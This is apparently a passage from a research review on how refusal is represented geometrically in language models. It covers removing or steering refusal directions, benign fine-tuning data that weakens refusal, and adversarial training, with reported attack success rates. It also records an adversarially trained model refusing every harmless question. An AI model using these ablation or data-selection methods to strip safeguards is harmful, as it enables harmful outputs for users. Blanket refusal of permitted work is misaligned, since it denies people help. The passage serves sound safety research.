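Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that one direction was enough in small Qwen models but not in larger ones. The method trains a classifier $f$ to distinguish harmful from harmless activations, then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. These are the leading eigenvectors of

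$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

This has the form of a covariance matrix, with gradients in place of deviations from the mean. A direction therefore ranks highly if the classifier is sensitive to it, even when the activations vary little along it. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered after the removals.

| Model | No removal | Difference of means | 1 direction from $M$ | 3 directions | 5 directions |
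|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing up to ten random directions did not change refusal in the two largest models. In the smallest model, random removals raised compliance from 22% to 45%, so general disruption may account for a large part of the effect there.

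Winninger concludes that refusal in large reasoning models occupies a multi-dimensional subspace. The 8B results support this, but the 14B results are less clear because removing five directions hardly worked either. The method deletes only part of each direction after the first, so the test may not have removed enough. Qwen 3 models also reason at length before answering, while the directions come from the end of the prompt. The reasoning could therefore determine or change whether the model refuses, along directions that this analysis did not cover.

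Model size alone is unlikely to explain this. Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from an older Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, and the model then complied with 78% of harmful requests.

The number of directions needed also depends on how researchers find them. In Qwen 3 8B, removing three of Winninger's directions led to 62% compliance, while removing three from the cone method of Wollschläger and colleagues led to 28%. A removal test may therefore fail because the directions were poorly chosen rather than because many directions are relevant.

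The first direction still mattered most. When Winninger removed only the next four, the effect was much smaller. Adding the first direction made Qwen 3 8B refuse harmless requests. Adding the second did so only for some requests before the output became nonsense, and adding the others had no clear effect. These smaller directions help maintain refusals but can't start one, so they don't meet the definition of a concept cone.

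Further training can also make refusal less dependent on a direction that once had a large effect. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three ordinary tasks in turn, mixing in a fixed set of 500 safety examples. One method trained the model on the answers supplied with those examples. Another, distillation, trained it to reproduce the original model's output scores on them.

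The original Llama refused 97% of harmful prompts, and removing its refusal direction eliminated 69% of those refusals. After distillation, removal eliminated 71% of refusals. After training on the supplied answers, the model refused every prompt, and removing its newly computed refusal direction eliminated only 6% of refusals. The original Mistral depended less on its refusal direction than the original Llama did, since removing it eliminated 42% of refusals.

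Ruellan and Benavides-Prado computed each direction at one fixed layer and token position. The low figure could therefore mean that refusal now depends on many directions, or that a single effective direction exists at another layer or position. The result still shows that a model can refuse more reliably while depending less on the usual difference-of-means direction.

A model can also keep its original refusal direction and still be unsafe. After distillation, Mistral's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, and the model complied with 47% of harmful requests, close to the original model's 52%. After training on supplied answers, the cosine similarity was 0.72 and compliance was 1%.

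### How one direction can serve many detectors

Much of the dispute disappears if we distinguish recognising a reason to refuse from producing the refusal. Suppose a model has 20 detectors, each for one kind of harmful request, and all of them write to the same direction $r$ in a later layer:

$$x' = x + \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{20} g_k(x)\Big)\,r$$

Each $g_k$ can be a complicated, non-linear function of the earlier activation $x$, but the part these functions add always lies along $r$ and has rank 1. Removing $r$ stops every refusal, while removing a direction that only one detector uses stops only one kind of refusal. Nakamura makes the same general point, that a distributed computation will look low-rank if its result goes into a small subspace.

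This picture explains why the sixth direction had a narrow effect in the study by Pan and colleagues, and why Joad and colleagues found a shared core. It is also consistent with a model keeping information about harm after it stops refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, credits that finding to Zhao and colleagues.

A single output direction does not explain everything. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found suggest that several signals contribute to the decision to refuse, and the Qwen 3 results suggest that some of these signals can replace one another. Researchers describe both findings as multi-dimensional refusal, but the findings point to different arrangements. If a refusal needs several signals at once, removing any one of them stops it, whereas if any one signal can trigger a refusal, all of them have to be removed. A model could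 combine the two arrangements.

Effective rank cannot show whether refusal requires all of the dominant directions or any one of them. Suppose two models produce the same activations for harmful prompts, with equal variance along two coordinates and high average values on both. The entropy rank of the class covariance is then 2 in both models. One model refuses only when both coordinates are high, and the other refuses when either is high. Removing one coordinate stops the first model from refusing but not the second.

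## Whether a higher rank makes refusal more or less robust

A model's refusals can fail when someone with access to its activations deletes directions from them, when someone without that access disguises a harmful request, or when further training weakens refusal, even unintentionally. In one study, models with a higher effective rank were more robust to having a direction deleted. In another, a higher effective rank was associated with more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The two studies measured different matrices, and a higher rank does not consistently indicate that refusal is more or less robust.

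### Why a higher rank might help

The argument for a higher rank starts from the share of the refusal residuals that one direction can hold. If their stable rank is $s$, the leading direction holds a share $1/s$ of their total squared length, and any $k$ directions together hold at most $k/s$. Deleting a share $\tau$ therefore requires

$$k \;\ge\; \tau s$$

directions.

Nakamura makes the converse argument about the alignment shift matrix. If $k$ directions account for 95% of the squared shift, someone who has both models can undo that 95% by replacing the later model's components along those directions with the earlier model's. Nakamura limits this argument to direct changes to the activations, so it does not cover disguised prompts or further fine-tuning.

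Both arguments are about squared length, but the removal tests in the previous section showed that a direction with little variance can affect refusal more than one with a lot. A higher rank also only gives an attacker more directions to delete, which is a small obstacle for someone who can already edit the activations. To delete 95% of the squared displacement between the harmful prompts and the benign mean, they need at least two directions when the stable rank is 1.5 and at least three when it is 3.

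### Varied refusals and the removal of one direction

In the chemistry experiment, Labunets trained copies of one model to refuse the same 40 questions. More varied openings raised the stable rank and made removing the refusal direction less effective. Before the removal, each copy refused about 60% of the questions.

Comparing copies at similar refusal rates matters because if a model refuses only 20% of requests, its refusal rate can't fall by more than 20 percentage points. Labunets also tested each refusal direction on the same questions used to compute it, which favoured the attacker. The weaker effect therefore can't be due to a direction failing to carry over to new prompts.

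Labunets also followed two of the copies through training. Removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points in the copy with 8 openings and by at most 37.5 points in the copy with 16. If these rates cover all 40 questions, the copies lost 22 and 15 refusals, a difference that could partly be due to chance. The trend across all five copies is better evidence than this pair.

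Resistance to removal also depended on the amount of training. The effect of removal was largest around the time the refusal rate first reached its maximum, and it declined with further training, although the openings stayed the same. Labunets plots the refusal rates at these steps but not the stable ranks, so we cannot tell whether the rank rose as the effect declined.

A comparison on the original model, without fine-tuning, points the same way. Labunets took groups of 80 harmful prompts and removed each group's own refusal direction. In groups whose residuals had a higher stable rank, this increased harmful replies less and reduced refusals slightly less. However, the groups contained different prompts, and some may just have been harder to get the model to comply with.

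These experiments show that varied refusals can make one kind of attack less effective in one small model. Labunets did not test removing several directions and doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence. If a copy's stable rank were 3, three directions could account for all of its squared displacement, so the obvious next test is to remove two or three directions from the same copies.

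### Data that weakens refusal and raises the rank

Fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary instructions can weaken its refusals, even if the data contain nothing harmful. Li and colleagues looked for the examples responsible.

They first looked for the layer that most influences refusal. They scaled each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and counted refusals on 110 harmless instructions with dangerous-sounding verbs, such as "kill time". The count changed most when they scaled layer 13 in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and layer 18 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

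At that layer, Li and colleagues averaged the activations for the same 100 harmful requests twice, once with harmful answers attached and once with refusals. They scored each candidate training example by its cosine similarity to the harmful average minus its cosine similarity to the refusal average. They then fine-tuned separate copies of each model on the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. The table shows how often the models fine-tuned on examples from Alpaca gave harmful answers to requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

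| Model | Before fine-tuning | 1,000 random examples | 1,000 highest-scoring | 1,000 lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5% | 15% | 35.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 18.5% | 39% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6% | 11% | 31% | 0.5% |

Li and colleagues fitted Pan and colleagues' linear map $W$ using activations on DirectHarm4, another set of harmful requests. In all three models, the map had a higher effective rank after training on the highest-scoring examples than on the lowest-scoring ones, and the gap grew with depth. They suggest that the harmful requests now produce more diverse directions in the activations, and that this compromises safety.

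Another possible explanation is the length of the examples. In Llama 3, the highest-scoring Alpaca examples had answers averaging 354 tokens, and 516 of the 1,000 were lists. The lowest-scoring ones averaged 47 tokens, and only 4 were lists. Long, varied answers could change the activations in more directions than short ones, whether or not refusal suffers. Measuring the rank after training on long examples that leave refusal intact would help separate the effect of length from that of weakened refusal.

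It is also unclear which matrix the rank describes. Pan and colleagues measured $W - I$, but Li and colleagues refer only to $W$. If fine-tuning changed nothing and the fit were perfect, $W$ would be the identity. The identity's singular values are all equal, so its entropy rank is as high as possible. A higher rank of $W$ could therefore mean that the model changed less.

The rank could also depend on the fitting method, even more than in the study by Pan and colleagues, because the success rates on DirectHarm4 are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests only 400 prompts. There is much better evidence that some harmless-looking examples weaken refusal than that rank explains why.

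### How both results can be true

The two studies differ in almost every respect that affects the meaning of the rank.

| | Labunets | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | Refusal residuals of one model | Fitted map between two models |
| Measure | Stable rank | Entropy rank |
| Training | Teaches the model to refuse | Ordinary instructions, some of which weaken refusal |
| Outcome | Refusals left after removing one direction | Harmful answers from an unedited model |

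Even if both had used the same matrix and measure, the results could still differ, because effective rank does not depend on the sign of a change. Reversing the sign of every entry in a matrix leaves its singular values the same, so a change that teaches refusal has the same effective rank as the opposite change, which erases it.

The same stable rank can accompany both refusal that resists removal and the complete loss of refusal. Suppose a model receives equal numbers of three kinds of harmful request, whose representations all start at the benign mean. Safety training moves each kind one unit away from that mean, in three perpendicular directions. The refusal residuals then have a stable rank of 3, and deleting one direction affects only one kind of request. Later training moves every request back to the benign mean, and the model stops refusing. The shift matrix for this second step also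 has a stable rank of 3.

The stable rank of the refusal residuals can also rise because refusal has become weaker. A shorter refusal direction raises the stable rank even if the spread of the harmful activations stays the same. The harmful activations then lie closer to the benign ones, which could well make the model more likely to comply.

A higher rank suggests more robust refusal only alongside other evidence, such as an equally long refusal direction and an unchanged refusal rate. Labunets held the refusal rate roughly constant, which rules out the simplest version of this problem, but did not report the lengths of the refusal directions in the chemistry copies.

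### Equal ranks and opposite results in a small network

Nakamura tested more directly whether a high rank protects a safety rule, using small artificial networks that can be trained to have a chosen rank. Each network has three layers and a hidden width of 128, and it takes 20 random numbers as input. Its ordinary task is to output 1 if $x_4x_5 - x_6x_7$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The safety rule overrides this task and requires an output of 0 whenever $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are all greater than 1. Compliance is the share of those inputs on which the network outputs 0.

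Nakamura taught the rule in several ways and, for each, divided the 95% threshold rank of the shift matrix by the width. Adding a single fixed vector to the activations gave a ratio of 0.008, or one direction out of 128. Ordinary fine-tuning gave about 0.17, or 22 directions. Fine-tuning with an extra term that rewarded a high stable rank gave 0.33 to 0.40, or 42 to 51 directions. As intended, the ratio was higher when training spread the change more widely.

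Nakamura then deleted the leading directions of the shift matrix from the last hidden layer and measured compliance again. The table shows the average of three runs per network.

| Weight on the extra term | Rank ratio | None removed | 20 removed | 40 removed | 80 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 96% | 76% | 26% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 94% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 86% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
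| 15 | 0.40 | 78% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 50 | 0.40 | 71% | 34% | 10% | 14% |

The networks with weights of 5 and 50 have the same rank ratio, yet one still complied fully after losing 80 directions and the other fell to 10% compliance after losing 40. Nakamura concludes that the rank is useful for diagnosis but should not be a training target, because training can raise it without making the safety rule more robust. The third column supports this, since a greater reward for rank made the networks follow the rule less often even before losing any directions.

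The 100% compliance figures don't necessarily show that the network still applies the safety rule, because a network that has lost most of its activation may give the same answer to every input. It complies perfectly if that answer is 0 and never complies if it is 1. In the network with a weight of 5, compliance rose from 86% to 100% as Nakamura removed directions, which is odd if those directions carried the safety rule.

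The 10% figure raises the same suspicion. The correct answer to the ordinary task is 0 on half of all inputs, and also on half of the inputs the safety rule covers. A network that forgot the rule and went back to doing the ordinary task would therefore comply about 50% of the time. Compliance of 10% means the damaged network mostly answers 1, even where the ordinary task calls for 0.

The contrast may thus partly reflect which answer each network gives by default when damaged. Accuracy on the ordinary task after each removal would show how much of the network still works, but Nakamura reports only compliance. The results are good evidence that networks with equal ranks can respond to removal in opposite ways, but weaker evidence that the network with 100% compliance had learned a robust version of the rule.

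### Large changes in robustness at a constant rank

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, found large changes in robustness with almost no change in effective rank. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B in two separate 500-step runs. One used ordinary conversations. The other added adversarial training, in which an automated search kept updating a pool of disguised harmful requests while the model learned to refuse them.

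The table shows how often a fixed set of disguised requests succeeded and how often the models refused the harmless questions in XSTest.

| Step | Attacks succeed, adversarial | Attacks succeed, ordinary | Harmless refused, adversarial | Harmless refused, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 50.5% | 100% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0% | 57% | 100% | 8% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 58.8% | 66.4% | 7.6% |
| 500 | 25% | 57.8% | 22.8% | 7.6% |

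The effective rank stayed between about 1.23 and 1.27 in both runs, so it can't explain why one run resisted the attacks and the other did not, or why the adversarial model lost much of its resistance between steps 100 and 500. Lan and colleagues report the participation ratio separately, so the effective rank here is probably the entropy rank.

The early resistance had little practical value because the adversarial model resisted attacks by being unhelpful in general. At step 50, it gave no helpful answer to any of 60 benign prompts. By step 500, it gave clearly helpful answers to 25% of them. When Lan and colleagues generated new attacks for each checkpoint instead of reusing the fixed set, the attack success rate was still 0% at step 50, but it rose to 41.5% at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500.

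The constant rank comes from another matrix, in which each row is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and safe prompts at one layer and token position. Each difference is a refusal direction, and the rank is the number of dimensions these directions span. Taking the means removes all variation among the harmful prompts, so the matrix would be the same whether their activations varied around each mean along one direction or fifty.

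The stable rank also could not vary much, because a single direction held at least 95% of the total squared length at every checkpoint, which limits the rank to about 1.05. Differences in vector length between layers may contribute to this. If a late-layer vector is five times as long as an early-layer one, it adds 25 times as much squared length, so changes in the shorter vector hardly affect the rank. The study is good evidence that this particular rank does not track robustness, but it doesn't show that the number of directions involved in refusal stays constant.

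The layer containing the best direction to remove did change. Lan and colleagues scored each candidate direction on how well it controlled refusal, and excluded those whose removal changed the model's predictions on safe prompts too much. In the adversarial run, the best candidate was in layer 23 or 24 up to step 100 and in the first layer from step 250. In the ordinary run, it had moved to an early layer by step 50. Such a move does not necessarily change the rank, because the rank does not depend on which layer each row came from.

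In the adversarial model at step 500, removing the three leading directions at the selected layer lowered attack success from 25% to 0% and raised refusals of harmless questions from 22.8% to 96.8%. The model then refused nearly everything, whereas in most of the tests in the previous section, removal made models refuse less. In the ordinary model, the same kind of removal lowered attack success only from 57.8% to 48.8%.

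Perhaps the adversarial model had learned to refuse any input that looked unusual, and removing the leading directions made every input look unusual. Lan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their result shows that we cannot predict from a low rank whether removing those directions will switch refusal off or on. At step 50, removing them instead reduced refusals of harmless questions from 100% to 0%, but every reply to those questions was empty or nonsensical, so the refusal rate alone would have wrongly suggested that over-refusal was fixed.

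### Reducing the model's dimensions

In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) argue that reducing the number of dimensions available to a model makes refusal less vulnerable, which would count against the idea that a high rank protects it. They suggest that wide models represent abstract concepts along clear linear directions, which attackers can exploit by steering the activations.

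The supporting experiment uses emotion because the smaller models had no safety-trained version. A linear classifier distinguished prompts about positive emotions from prompts about negative ones more accurately in models with over 2,000 dimensions than in narrower models. But wider models are also usually larger and better trained, so width may not be the cause.

They also give a mathematical argument based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels. For linear classifiers with weights of length at most $L$, normally distributed activations of width $D$ and $N$ examples, the complexity is at most proportional to

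$$L\sqrt{\frac{D}{N}}$$

Halving the width lowers this bound by about 29%. But the bound limits how flexible linear classifiers can be in general, so lowering it does not imply that a particular direction, such as the one between harmful and benign prompts, becomes harder to find.

Teo and colleagues tried two ways of reducing dimensions. The first applies a random projection, which roughly preserves distances, to the queries and keys (the vectors that determine where attention goes) in one attention head of every layer. The second inserts a bottleneck after an early layer to compress the activation to about half its width and then expand it again. They then fine-tuned the modified models on refusals, adding ordinary answers for the bottleneck version. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests.

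| Model | Original | Original, steered | Attention projection, steered | Bottleneck, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 97% | 3% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 92% | 41% | 90% | 82% |
| Qwen2 7B | 99% | 11% | 89% | 23% |

Fine-tuning accounts for part of the gain in Llama 2. Without projection, the same two kinds of fine-tuning raised its refusal rate under steering from 3% to 66% and 55%, respectively. They helped little or not at all in Gemma and Qwen2, so most of the gain in those models came from the projections. The bottleneck worked well in Llama 2 and Gemma but barely in Qwen2.

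With the attention projection, the model performed close to the original on text and instructions like those in its training data, but it failed on many prompts that asked for database queries, dialogue summaries or solutions to maths problems. The bottleneck kept performance much closer to the original. Neither version fully restored normal behaviour under steering. The steered Llama 2 refused 63% of benign requests with the attention projection and 30% with the bottleneck, while the original refused 100% with steering and none without it.

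These results don't establish that a lower effective rank makes refusal more robust. Teo and colleagues didn't measure effective rank, and neither method confines later activations to fewer dimensions. The attention projection changes only how one head compares tokens, while the residual stream keeps its full width. Layers after the bottleneck can again add vectors in any direction.

Teo and colleagues plotted activations along their two leading principal directions and found that harmful and benign prompts no longer formed separate groups. They suggest that the models may now encode safety non-linearly. But the two kinds of prompt could still differ along a third direction with less variance, which the plot would not show. Training a linear classifier on all the coordinates would be a better test of whether they are still linearly separable.

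The results of Teo and colleagues and those of Labunets are easier to reconcile if we ask how much of refusal an attacker can control through a single direction. Varied openings raised the stable rank, spread refusal over more directions, and made removing one direction less effective. The projections, which restricted the model's dimensions and were meant to leave it with fewer directions, also made steering along one direction less effective.

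### Refusal after later fine-tuning

Later training can change refusal without changing the number of directions involved. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a study of how to fine-tune models without losing their refusals, extracts a small set of refusal directions from the original model and analyzes the effects of fine-tuning in two ways. It keeps these directions fixed and tracks how the fine-tuned model's activations move relative to them. Separately, it extracts a new set from the fine-tuned model and compares it with the original set.

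The two analyses can give very different results. Suppose the refusal direction has length 10 and fine-tuning rotates it by 60 degrees without changing its length. The distance between the harmful and benign means along the original direction falls from 10 to 5, so the first analysis shows that half of the original signal is lost. The second shows a new refusal direction as long as the old one. The model may refuse less if later layers still respond to the original direction, but it may refuse as before if they have adapted to the new one.

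Rotating every refusal residual by the same amount leaves the singular values unchanged, and halving them all leaves each singular value's share of the total unchanged. The harmful activations could therefore turn away from the directions that later layers read, or move halfway back to the benign mean, without changing any measure of effective rank.

The amount of rotation is not a reliable sign of low robustness either. Lan and colleagues compared the three leading directions at step 500 with those at an early reference checkpoint. The largest angle between the two sets was 53 degrees in the ordinary run and 43 degrees in the adversarial run. The ordinary model was also less robust, but the difference in angle is small compared with the difference in attack success, which was 57.8% for the ordinary model and 25% for the adversarial one. The angles are also only roughly comparable, because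 the runs used different reference checkpoints and candidate directions.

In a clearer case, Li and colleagues found that the two Llama models' activations on harmful requests stayed close to their original positions after training on the lowest-scoring examples, but moved much further after training on the highest-scoring ones. In Qwen 2.5, the activations moved after both kinds of training, yet the lowest-scoring examples barely weakened its refusals. Qwen gave harmful answers to 9.25% of the requests in DirectHarm4 before fine-tuning, 0.25% after training on the lowest-scoring examples from Alpaca, and 9.5% after training on those from Dolly, a second instruction dataset.

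Refusal can also weaken while harmful and benign requests remain distinguishable in the activations. Lan and colleagues note that directions in late layers can still separate the two classes at checkpoints where they are no longer the best way to control refusal. The mismatch was even plainer in the experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado in the previous section, where the version of Mistral that kept its refusal direction almost unchanged complied with far more harmful requests than the version whose direction had turned further.
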